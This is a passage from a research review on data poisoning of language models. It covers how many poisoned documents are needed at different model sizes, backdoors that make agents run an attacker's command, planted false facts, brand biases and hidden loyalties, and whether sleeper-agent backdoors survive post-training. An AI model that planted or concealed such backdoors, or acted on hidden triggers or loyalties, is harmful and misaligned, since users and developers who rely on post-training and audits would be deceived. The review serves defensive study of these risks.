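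Wan and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at carrying poisoned information from one task to another. That would explain the first result but not the second.

### Twenty-four models from eight families

Results from three model sizes in one family, reported without error bars, could not settle the question. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, therefore fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight families: Gemma and Gemma 2, Llama 2, 3 and 3.1, Qwen 1.5 and 2, and Yi 1.5. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% (25 to 100 examples) were poisoned. At each poisoning rate, the numbers of poisoned and clean examples were the same for every model size.

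The researchers tried three kinds of poison. The first two were harmful requests with helpful answers and hostile commentary about a politician, each mixed into the same passages from books. The third was a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code when the prompt states a particular year.

Another language model graded the results. For the first kind of poison, it scored the harmfulness of each model's answers to 50 harmful requests from 0 to 1. Refusals scored 0, and more specific and convincing answers scored higher. Scores for the other two kinds ran from −1 to 1 and also depended on quality. The researchers then subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning from its score afterward to measure how much it had learned.

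They fitted this learned score with a regression on the logarithm of model size:

learned score = family constant + poison-rate constant + β × log N

The family constants account for average differences between families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2, so β reflects comparisons between smaller and larger models within a family. The table gives the results after five passes through the data. Its last column was calculated on the assumption that the logarithms are natural.

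| Kind of poison | β | Standard error | p-value | Rise in score for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.06 |

Larger models learned more from the same poisoned data in the first two cases. The evidence for this trend is weakest for the code backdoor, which is the most similar to the pretraining attacks because it is the only one of the three with a trigger. Results from OpenAI's models also hint at the opposite trend. GPT-4o mini learned a moderate version of the code backdoor at the highest poisoning rate, while GPT-4o, presumably the larger model, did not.

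Bowen and colleagues also checked whether model size matters less when there are fewer poisoned examples. After one pass through the data, size did matter less for harmful answers and political bias. By the fifth pass, this pattern had disappeared for harmful answers and reversed for political bias. The code backdoor never showed a clear pattern. None of these tests used fewer than 25 poisoned examples.

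A higher score at a fixed poison count does not by itself imply a lower threshold count. If the score also rises by δ for each unit increase in log P, where P is the poison count, a larger model reaches a given score with fewer poisoned examples, and b = β/δ. The published regression tables give β but not δ, so they establish the direction of the effect for most model families but not the value of b.

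### The Gemma 2 exception

Larger versions of Gemma 2 were less susceptible to poisoning than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues singled out this family after seeing the results, and the most extreme of eight families is likely to look more extreme than it is. To correct for this, they used a statistical method that pulls each family's slope towards the average.

The corrected slope for Gemma 2 was still −0.063 for harmful answers, with a 96% probability that the true slope is negative, and −0.141 for political bias, with a probability above 99.9%. For the code backdoor, the probability of a negative slope was only 64%, so the direction is unclear.

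The smallest model may explain the exception. Gemma 2 2B was more vulnerable than other models of about its size, which would make vulnerability fall with size within the Gemma 2 family even if the larger versions were no more robust than usual. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may also have contributed, but the researchers did not test either explanation.

Leaving Gemma 2 out of the regression made the size trend statistically significant for all three kinds of poison at every stage of training, except for a borderline result for the code backdoor after one pass. Whether the trend for the code backdoor is significant therefore depends on one of the eight model families, and a different selection of families could shift the average slope again.

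### Better poison can matter more than a larger model

In July 2025 an overlapping team published a follow-up, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025). A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Jailbreak-tuning adds jailbreaks to the harmful training examples, so that fine-tuning makes the model more susceptible to them.

Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B varied the number of harmful examples, the learning rate and the number of passes over the training data. As few as 10 harmful examples in a training set of 5,000 could remove refusals almost entirely. At low counts, examples with stronger jailbreaks did much more damage than plain harmful examples. The difference shrank when the poison count, learning rate and number of passes were all high, because every method then worked well.

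Both models have about 8 billion parameters, so these runs don't test the effect of model size. They do show that changing the content of the poisoned examples can greatly alter how many an attacker needs. Comparing a large model in one study with a small model in another is therefore of little use unless both studies used the same poison.

Murphy and colleagues also found that some newer commercial models were easier to corrupt. Raising the share of harmful examples from 2% to 100% increased harmfulness by about 50 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but only 10 to 20 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, probably because 2% was already enough to cause most of the harm. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because model generations also differ in training data, safety training and many other ways.

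### Pretraining at a fixed rate

Some pretraining experiments compare model sizes at a fixed poison rate, which can make larger models look more vulnerable than they are. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) trained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison was short dialogues favouring one company or brand over a competitor. The researchers measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted name than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

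At a poison rate of 0.001%, this preference rose by 3.0 percentage points over a clean model at the smallest size and by 11.2 points at the largest. But the largest model had also trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens. The rates tested were factors of ten apart, so some models of different sizes received similar amounts of poison and can be compared.

| Poisoned tokens | Shift in the smaller model | Shift in the larger model |
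|---|---|---|
| about 0.27 million | 9.5 points (65 million parameters) | 11.1 points (709 million) |
| about 0.56 million | 16.0 points (150 million) | 11.2 points (1.3 billion) |
| about 2.7 million | 18.6 points (65 million) | 17.6 points (709 million) |
| about 5.6 million | 20.1 points (150 million) | 18.7 points (1.3 billion) |

With similar amounts of poison, the larger models are not consistently less affected, although they were trained on 9 to 11 times as much clean text. The absolute amount of poison again predicts the effect much better than the poisoning rate does, and a and b again seem to be roughly equal. The comparison is coarse because each score averages only 20 test questions for each of three pairs of names.

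This is a little surprising for a belief with no trigger, since clean text about the same companies should weaken the poison's effect. Perhaps ordinary web pages seldom compare the companies in this way. The dialogue format may also have acted as a trigger, since Graf and colleagues used it in both the poison and the test.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also reports that attack success rises with model size when the poisoning rate is fixed. In that study too, any increase in training data would have increased the number of poisoned examples.

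General damage may be worse in a larger model than in a smaller one at high poison rates, but milder at very low rates. Halder and colleagues trained models on 9 to 40 billion tokens, depending on model size, and fitted a curve of damage against poison rate for each. The larger models' curves were higher and steeper. A steeper curve falls faster as the poison rate drops, so a larger model's curve could cross below a smaller model's.

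### Why the size trend may be partly an artefact

More capable models get higher harmfulness scores even when they are no more willing to comply with harmful requests. Suppose a small and a large model both comply with half of these requests after poisoned fine-tuning, and the grader gives the small model's answers an average of 0.6 and the large model's 0.9. Their overall scores are then 0.30 and 0.45. This gap of 0.15 is as large as the effect Bowen and colleagues found for a tenfold increase in size. Subtracting the score before fine-tuning doesn't correct for it, because a model that refuses scores 0 however capable it is.

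Bowen and colleagues included answer quality in their measure because misuse requires a model that is both willing and able to help. This is a reasonable measure of danger, but because it also depends on ability, it can't isolate how many poisoned examples it takes to change a model's behaviour. Souly and colleagues warned of this bias when explaining why they trained models to switch to German instead.

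Training settings can also distort comparisons between model sizes. Bowen and colleagues used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data for models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In Wan and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model, a learning rate one tenth as high cut the attack's success from 92.8% to 29.9%, and stopping after two passes instead of ten cut it to 21.4%. Both figures are lower than the roughly 40% that their smallest model reached with the standard settings. A learning rate that suits large models better than small ones could therefore create or hide a trend with size.

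Developers usually lower the learning rate for larger models in pretraining, which may hide an effect of model size. Halder and colleagues, for instance, halved the rate between their smallest and largest models. In fine-tuning, a lower learning rate raises the number of poisoned examples an attack needs. If the same is true in pretraining, larger models trained at the same rate as small ones would need fewer poisoned documents than they do now.

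Bowen and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters, using a method called LoRA. They argue that LoRA trains about the same share of parameters in every model, so they doubt that training all the parameters would change the trend. However, they gave the added parameters the same "rank", or inner width, in every model. With a fixed rank, the number of added parameters in a layer grows in proportion to the layer's width, while the number of original parameters grows roughly with its square. Training therefore adjusted a smaller share of the parameters in larger models, and it isn't clear which way that biases the result.

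Safety training differs between model families and perhaps between sizes within a family, but the family constants in the regression correct only for differences between families. Larger models may also lose their safety training more easily, rather than learning from the poisoned examples faster. Even harmless data can weaken safety training. OpenAI's automatic checks blocked a version of GPT-4o mini that Bowen and colleagues had fine-tuned on only book passages. Because the researchers compared each model with its state before any fine-tuning, the learned score may partly reflect this general loss of safety training.

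They suggest testing whether the size trend is equally strong for harmless behaviour. The political-bias experiment partly tests this, since it depends less on overcoming refusals. The larger models did learn more in that experiment.

Finally, results from fine-tuning may not hold for pretraining. A model that has finished pretraining can attach a planted behaviour to knowledge it already has, and larger models usually have more knowledge. During pretraining, a model learns the backdoor at the same time as everything else. The value of b could therefore differ between the two stages.

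The value of b also doesn't have to be constant across model sizes. Bowen and colleagues cite an attack by Danny Halawi and colleagues that first teaches a model a cipher and then trains it on harmful examples written in that cipher. GPT-4 learned the cipher, but GPT-3.5 did not. If a smaller model is unable to learn a behaviour, adding more poisoned examples may not help at all, and no power law can describe that threshold.

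### What a controlled test would need

In most model families that researchers have fine-tuned, larger models learn more from the same amount of poisoned data. For pretraining, the best-controlled evidence is still Wei and colleagues' memorization experiment, in which the larger models needed fewer copies of a passage to memorize it.

Zhang and colleagues also kept the amount of text fixed when they studied backdoors in pretraining, but their main poison rate came to about 100 million tokens, or 60,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. That is more than 200 times the number of documents that was enough for a gibberish backdoor, so an attack may work at every model size even if different sizes need very different numbers of poisoned documents.

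Souly and colleagues trained their two smallest models using six combinations of model size and training set size, but they tested no poisoned example counts between 100 and 250. Testing four counts in that range, each about 20% higher than the last, would fill this gap. With three seeds each, this would take 72 runs, as many as in the original study but all on small models. If the thresholds were reasonably sharp, the results would determine both a and b to within about 0.15.

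## How many documents more complex behaviours need

Gibberish and German are easy behaviours to plant because producing them takes no planning and hardly any skill. An attacker might instead want to plant a damaging action, a false belief or a lasting bias, and writers disagree about whether 250 documents would be enough for these. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, take this figure as a sign that a small number of documents can poison a language model of any size. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that the experiment tested gibberish and doesn't show that an attacker could plant complex behaviours with as few documents.

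In the formula P* = k × D^a × N^(−b), a harder behaviour may differ only in having a larger k. An attacker would then need more documents, perhaps far more, but the number would still stay flat as models and training sets grew together. A harder behaviour could also have different exponents, which would make the number rise or fall with scale. There is fairly clear evidence that k can be much larger, but much less evidence about the exponents.

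### An agent that runs an attacker's command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) describes a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command. The agent turns a user's request into commands for the user's computer, so the backdoor could do real damage.

The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. In the main runs, poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. Every model then went through three stages of clean post-training: supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with checkable results.

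They tested two triggers. One was a string that does not occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent reads. The other was a pattern that occurs naturally in some users' requests. The table shows attack success after all training, averaged over three seeds, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

| Model size | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
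| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 2.1% (0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

The amounts of poison and clean text were the same at every model size, so extra poison can't explain why the larger models were more vulnerable. Better writing can't explain it either, because the researchers only checked whether a reply contained the command. This comparison is therefore cleaner than most in fine-tuning, and its result suggests b is above zero for this behaviour.

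The trend is less certain than it looks from the averages. With the ordinary trigger, the best seed of the smallest model beat the worst seed of the middle one, and with the rare trigger the ranges for neighbouring sizes overlap. Most developers vary the learning rate with model size, but the researchers used the same rate at every size, which may have strengthened the trend.

### What post-training changed

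Clean fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor. Right after pretraining, the models ran the command on 8.0%, 2.9% and 30.2% of prompts with the ordinary trigger, in order of model size. Supervised fine-tuning raised these figures to 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0%. According to the researchers, the pretrained models could not yet handle the test's conversation format, which hid what they had learned. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed the figures by only a few percentage points.

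The size trend may therefore arise because larger models learn the rule more firmly from the same documents or, as the researchers suspect, because they keep more of it during post-training. The tests right after pretraining cannot settle this, because the unfamiliar format may have hidden what the models had learned. If the cause is better retention, experiments that stop after pretraining, such as those with gibberish, would not show the trend.

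Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned agents never ran the command on a standard set of 300 command-line tasks. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

### One success in 32 tries

The success rates above are higher than those for a single attempt. For each prompt, the researchers drew 32 replies and counted a success if at least one contained the command. They chose this measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. In a single attempt with the ordinary trigger, the average success rates were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%, in order of model size. With the rare trigger, the largest model's average was 1.8%.

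If every prompt had the same probability p of success in one try, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − p)^32.

If the backdoor has probability p of working on each attempt, the chance that it works at least once in 32 attempts is 48% when p is 2% and 97% when p is 10%. If p were 50.9% for every prompt, practically none would fail 32 times in a row. About 7% of the prompts did so in the largest model, so the backdoor must work much more readily on some requests than on others.

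The number of documents needed also depends on how success is measured. The SilentCall experiments required single tries to succeed 90% of the time. By that standard, even half a million documents would not have been enough for this agent backdoor at any size tested.

The researchers tested the two triggers on different tasks, so the results don't show that ordinary patterns are easier to plant than rare strings. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set up software or systems, where running an extra command is natural. The rare trigger appeared in unrelated tasks, from which the researchers had removed any request that might act as a trigger on its own. Their tests without a trigger didn't include setup requests either, so some of the 92.7% may come from models that had linked the command to setup requests in general.

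### Stated rules and demonstrations

All these results come from documents that state the rule connecting the trigger to the command. The researchers also tried documents that demonstrate the behaviour, again at 0.1% of the tokens. With the ordinary trigger, the largest agent's success rate after all training was 3.2% with demonstrations and 92.7% with stated rules. With the rare trigger, the rates were 0.0% and 10.5%.

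The researchers suggest that a demonstration teaches a pattern of response, which clean post-training can easily overwrite. The model may instead treat a stated rule as a fact, which clean post-training does nothing to correct. The experiment did not test this explanation directly. The demonstrations also used different conversation formats from the finished agent, so the models may have tied the behaviour to those formats.

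The conversational format probably doesn't explain the whole problem. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on text that presented false facts as true. Conversations in which an assistant stated the fact worked as well as ordinary documents, as long as the model was trained on both sides of the conversation. This is consistent with the idea that stating something matters more than the format, although teaching a model a false fact is different from teaching it an action.

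The number of poisoned documents an attack needs is not fixed, even for one planted behaviour. With the same trigger, command and number of poisoned tokens, the attack on the largest agent either usually worked or almost always failed, depending on what the documents contained.

### From 500,000 documents down to 250

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also includes runs with far less poison, all using stated rules. The table combines these with the main runs and reports success in at least one of 32 tries, measured after all training.

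| Trigger | Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 250 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Rare | 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| Rare | 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| Rare | about 500,000 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary | 250 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | 2,500 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Ordinary | about 500,000 | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |

With 250 documents, none of the five agents ever ran the command. With 2,500, the best result was 1.4%, or about 22 of 32,000 replies. The same tasks without the trigger produced no such replies, so the backdoor had some effect, but the attack had practically failed.

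Document length accounts for some of the difference from the gibberish experiments. These documents are about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contain only 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues. A fairer comparison is with 2,500 of these documents, which contain about 500,000 tokens, and those barely worked either. However, Souly and colleagues measured gibberish before any post-training, whereas this backdoor had to survive three stages of it. It is unknown how much of the extra poison is needed to learn the behaviour and how much to keep it through post-training.

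The runs with 50,000 documents are hard to interpret. The middle model reached 20.8%, five times its average with 500,000 documents, while the other two stayed below 1%. Chance is the most likely reason, because each model was trained with only one seed at each document count below 500,000. Even in the main runs, the rare trigger's success rate in the middle model ranged from 0.3% to 9.4% across three seeds. Repeating the runs would have taken a lot of compute, since pretraining one 4-billion-parameter model took four and a half days on 16 processors.

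These results show that 250 documents were not enough for this behaviour, but they can't establish how the number needed changes with scale. With the ordinary trigger, the attack on the largest model failed at 250 documents and succeeded at about 500,000. There are no results in between, so the threshold could be anywhere in that 2,000-fold range. The amount of clean text also varied. In most of the low-count runs, the smallest model trained on 15 billion tokens and the middle one on 40 billion, while every model in the main runs trained on 100 billion.

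The number of documents needed could still be constant. If the threshold were 100,000 documents for every model size and training set, all the runs with 250 and 2,500 documents would still have failed.

### Brand preferences shift gradually

Unlike this backdoor, a planted preference has a small effect even with small amounts of poison. The next table lists all 15 poisoned base models that Graf and colleagues trained on short dialogues promoting one brand over another, sorted by their approximate number of poisoned tokens. The token counts are calculated from the published poison rates and model sizes.

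| Poisoned tokens | Models | Shift towards the promoted name |
|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 3.0 points |
| 60,000 | 150 million | 4.7 points |
| 104,000 | 260 million | 6.5 points |
| 260,000 and 284,000 | 65 million and 709 million | 9.5 and 11.1 points |
| 520,000 and 600,000 | 1.3 billion and 150 million | 11.2 and 16.0 points |
| 1.04 million | 260 million | 15.1 points |
| 2.6 and 2.84 million | 65 million and 709 million | 18.6 and 17.6 points |
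| 5.2 to 52 million | the five remaining models | 18.7 to 20.7 points |

Each tenfold increase in poison adds seven or eight points to the shift, until it levels off at about 20. The two results at 520,000 and 600,000 tokens fit this pattern least well, because the larger model shifted almost five points less with only slightly less poison. There is no sharp threshold, so the number of documents an attacker needs depends on how large a shift counts as success.

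The dialogues average about 40 words, so 260,000 tokens is roughly 5,000 dialogues. Graf and colleagues used only 40 different dialogues for each pair of names, so a model trained on that many tokens saw each dialogue about 130 times. This repetition could be one reason for the levelling off, although they did not vary the number of different dialogues.

The number of documents needed is no longer nearly constant after fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues trained each model further on clean conversations and measured the preference again. The shifts below, also calculated from their results, compare pairs of models with similar amounts of poison.

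| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model after fine-tuning | Larger model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.27 million | 5.5 points (65 million) | 1.5 points (709 million) |
| about 0.56 million | 5.3 points (150 million) | 2.3 points (1.3 billion) |
| about 2.7 million | 7.4 points (65 million) | 2.7 points (709 million) |
| about 5.6 million | 5.6 points (150 million) | 3.3 points (1.3 billion) |

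In every pair, the larger model kept the smaller shift, although the individual figures are small and come from a short test. An attacker would apparently need more poison to produce a given shift in the finished assistant if the model were larger, whereas the agent backdoor became more effective with model size. The two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the cause of these opposite trends. One difference is that clean conversations can change how a model answers everyday questions, while nothing in the agents' clean post-training contradicted the planted rule.

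### False facts and the decisions that depend on them

Teaching a model a false fact through fine-tuning usually takes thousands of documents. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents that treated a false claim as true. The model typically began to answer as if the claim were true after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens.

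The number of documents needed depended on how plausible the false claim was. By 10,000 documents, the model largely accepted false claims about recent events and subtle technical errors. It accepted blatant falsehoods less readily, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and its acceptance of them kept rising with more documents. The probability the original model assigned to the false answer predicted much of the variation in success across 24 claims. This fits the idea that poison is less effective when more clean data contradicts it. The original model's training data contained a great deal of correct physics, but probably little about a particular golfer's career decisions.

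For the more plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using new ones, as long as the number of training steps stayed the same. Repetition was less effective for blatant falsehoods.

Direct questions can overstate how firmly a model has learned a false fact. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on false statements about capital cities. After 1,000 statements per country, the models favoured the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions. With 500 statements, two small models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases.

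Tian and Rizoiu then tested whether the false facts affected decisions. A model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a given group of four cities, and a fixed program used the answers to choose one of eight cities. After 1,000 false statements per country, the program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after the same amount of training on true statements. This is partly because the program can correct one wrong answer. But even on individual questions where the true and false capitals required different answers, the smallest model gave the answer that fit the false capital only 42% of the time, compared with 27–29% for clean models.

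Larger models were not more vulnerable on this test. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the increase shrank with size, from 14.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 4.0 at 1.5 billion and 3.1 at 3 billion. Across families, size predicted the increase poorly, since it was 10.3 points for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and only 3.8 for the 48-billion-parameter model.

False facts can affect other tasks when the poison is more extensive. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 documents of many kinds and found that the models used most of the false claims in practical work, such as writing software for an oven after learning a wrong baking temperature. In a separate comparison with the number of documents fixed, more variety hardly changed answers to direct questions but clearly improved performance on indirect ones. The number of documents needed to implant a false fact therefore depends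 on whether success means repeating the fact or acting on it.

Far fewer examples can be enough to make a model repeat a story. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 short passages based on misleading Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The model then asserted in 15 of 36 answers that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. The passages made up 1.76% of a very small training set, so the result is weak evidence of the effect they would have in a pretraining corpus.

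Neither team kept the number of false documents fixed while increasing the clean data, so their results give an idea of how many are needed in further training, but not of whether that number depends on the amount of clean data.

### Vaccine misinformation

The best-known pretraining experiment on harmful false beliefs is by Alber and colleagues. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 false articles containing vaccine misinformation, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. A summary of the research by the medical centre NYU Langone also describes a significantly greater risk of medical harm at that share.

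This is eight times the 250 documents that were enough to make models produce gibberish, and a little more than twice as many tokens. The outcomes are hardly comparable, though, since the false articles only made harmful answers somewhat more common. We also can't tell from a 4.8% rise at one dose how many articles it would take to make a model reliably repeat a particular falsehood.

It is not yet known whether 2,000 articles would have the same effect in a corpus ten times as large. The amount of accurate writing about vaccines would normally grow too, and if that writing weakens the effect of the false articles, the number needed should grow with the corpus. The brand preferences did not clearly follow that pattern before fine-tuning, but medical misinformation would be a better test because there is plenty of accurate text on the same questions.

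### Behaviours without a fixed output

Even the agent backdoor ends in a fixed command that the model can memorize. The researchers who studied it don't know whether poisoned pretraining data could plant an equally durable behaviour that changes with the situation, such as inserting a different weakness into each program a coding agent edits.

Fine-tuning experiments suggest that more complex behaviours need many more poisoned examples. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that a model learned a backdoor with a fixed trigger from fewer than 1,000 examples. It was much slower to learn a hidden loyalty to one politician that depended on the context of a conversation. The loyalty stayed about equally strong when they kept the poison at roughly 48,000 exposures and added clean data until the poison's share fell from an eighth to a thirty-second.

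That is the closest thing to a dilution test for a complex behaviour, and the result resembles those for simple backdoors. But the loyalty may have required far fewer than 48,000 exposures, in which case the number needed could have risen considerably without changing the result. Banerjee and Aarne consider it unclear whether poisoned pretraining data could plant a sophisticated loyalty at all.

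## Whether planted behaviour survives later training as models grow

Developers post-train a model before deploying it, and this may weaken or remove behaviour planted by poisoned data during pretraining. The 250 documents that were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in pretraining may therefore be too few to leave one in the finished assistant.

In the one-weight model, where each poisoned document at first strengthens the backdoor by about the same amount, suppose that post-training leaves a share r of the weight. An attacker who wants the same weight in the finished model then needs about 1/r times as many documents. If r is a half, 250 becomes 500. Scale matters if r depends on model size. If the pretraining threshold follows N^(a − b) and r follows N^(−c), the threshold for the deployed model follows

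N^(a − b + c).

With a and b roughly equal, the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a behaviour in pretraining stays about the same as models grow. The number needed for the behaviour to remain in the deployed model still rises with size if larger models lose more of the behaviour in post-training (c above zero), and falls if they lose less. Researchers have found evidence for both.

### Four attacks through one post-training recipe

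Zhang and colleagues ran the first direct test of this in 2024. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the training data with one of four attacks. Every model then went through supervised fine-tuning on helpful conversations and safe answers to harmful requests, followed by preference training on the same data. They counted an attack as persistent if the finished model behaved measurably differently from an unpoisoned one.

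| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | yes | persisted, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may hold confidential text | yes | persisted, and beat a handwritten attack on clean models at all but the smallest size |
| Complying with harmful requests | yes | no consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Preferring one product, or a false answer | no | persisted as a bias towards the planted choice |

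The backdoor that makes a model output gibberish survived post-training when 0.001% of the training data was poisoned. That is a million tokens, about the length of 600 of the documents that Souly and colleagues used, so post-training may not greatly increase the number of poisoned documents this backdoor needs.

The third attack probably failed because safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor. The poison and the safety training also overlapped unusually closely, because the researchers took the harmful requests for both from the same collection. The poison still had some effect, since the trigger often made the models incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer.

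Only prompt repetition clearly became more effective with model size. The experiment was poorly suited to finding such trends because every model trained on 100 billion tokens, about 166 per parameter for the smallest model and 14 for the largest. This left the large models undertrained, and a developer would have given them more text. The models' average score on eight benchmarks rose only from 47% to 51% across the range of sizes, while the fully trained 7-billion-parameter version of the same design scores 63%.

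### Training against the backdoor

Souly and colleagues tested a harsher kind of post-training on their German backdoor. They wrote a "simulated alignment" set of 2,000 questions in German with answers in English. German stood in for harmful output, so these examples represented harmless answers to harmful requests.

Two GPT-3.5-turbo models had learned the backdoor, one from 90 poisoned examples and the other from 180. Training them on 50 to 100 corrective examples weakened it greatly, and 100 brought the attack success rate below 30%, though not to zero. Weakening the backdoor thus took about as few examples as planting it. In Pythia, which had learned the backdoor during continued pretraining, 250 gradient steps on the corrective set reduced attack success to almost nothing, whether or not the model had first gone through ordinary instruction training on 52,000 examples.

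These results are little evidence about what happens when a developer doesn't know what the attacker planted. The corrective examples had no trigger, but they taught the models not to write German, which was the planted behaviour. A developer would assemble such a set only if they suspected a switch to German. Standard safety training provides the equivalent for harmful answers, but developers have no reason to make it cover a preference for one car maker or running an unusual command on a user's computer.

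Souly and colleagues also caution that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small number of weights. A backdoor confined to those weights may be easier to remove than one planted during pretraining.

### Backdoors that researchers trained in deliberately

The best-known evidence that larger models retain backdoors comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. As Souly and colleagues summarise it, the team fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to write vulnerable code or a hostile sentence after a trigger. The backdoors persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning worked best against the backdoors, especially in smaller models.

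Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Their results are evidence about r, the share that survives later training, but not about how many documents in a pretraining corpus would produce a backdoor that strong. The larger models may also have learned the backdoor more firmly before the later training began.

Later work has made the size trend less certain. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, found that how well removal worked depended on the model and even on the optimizer used to insert the backdoor. Some effects were the opposite of those in the original study. For example, training a model on the conclusions of hidden reasoning, without the reasoning itself, seemed to make the backdoor less robust.

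In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a standard kind of backdoor persisted much less after clean fine-tuning in the larger of two Qwen2.5 models. Persistence was as high as 91% in the model with 0.5 billion parameters and only 4% in the one with 1.5 billion.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tracked a backdoor in software-engineering agents through later training. They inserted it by fine-tuning on 2,345 pairs of triggered and clean examples, then trained the agents on clean tasks, as an unsuspecting developer would. The trigger could appear at a random point in the agent's work or at the first possible point.

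| Model size | Random position: before, after fine-tuning, after reinforcement learning | First position: after fine-tuning, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100%, 8%, 7% | 0%, 0% |
| 7 billion | 100%, 20%, 20% | 2%, 2% |
| 30 billion | 100%, 7%, 8% | 6%, 12% |

Attack success rises with model size when the trigger is at the first position, but shows no consistent trend when the trigger is at a random position. Each figure is based on only 100 prompts, so the smaller differences could be chance. The 30-billion-parameter model is also hard to compare with the others because it comes from a newer generation and uses only about 3 billion of its parameters per token. Inserting the backdoor had also damaged it, cutting its score on a standard set of programming tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%.

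A firmer result is that supervised fine-tuning did nearly all the damage to the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the remainder largely alone.

### Opposite trends in 2026

Results for behaviour planted through pretraining data also conflict on the effect of model size. After clean post-training, larger agents ran the attacker's command more often in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, but larger models kept less of a planted brand preference in Graf and colleagues' experiments. The next table gives the share of the preference shift that remained after supervised fine-tuning, calculated from their results.

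| Poison rate | 65 million | 150 million | 260 million | 709 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40% | 28% | 25% | 4% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 58% | 33% | 19% | 15% | 18% |
| 0.001% | 60% | 66% | 65% | 14% | 21% |

Nobody can calculate the same share for the agents, because their attack success mostly rose during fine-tuning. Success right after pretraining also varied widely, from 1.3% to 85% among the three 4-billion-parameter models with the ordinary trigger.

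### Trigger or no trigger

The obvious difference is that the command had a trigger, which clean post-training left alone, and the brand preference did not.

In other experiments, however, the presence of a trigger predicts survival poorly. The preferences and false answers that Zhang and colleagues planted without a trigger persisted, while their triggered attack on safety training failed. Clean fine-tuning cut the success of Zhan and colleagues' triggered backdoor by 80% or more. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models whose pretraining text portrayed AI favourably stayed better aligned than others after identical post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. That disposition also had no trigger, but the post-training reinforced it, so this was a weak test of persistence.

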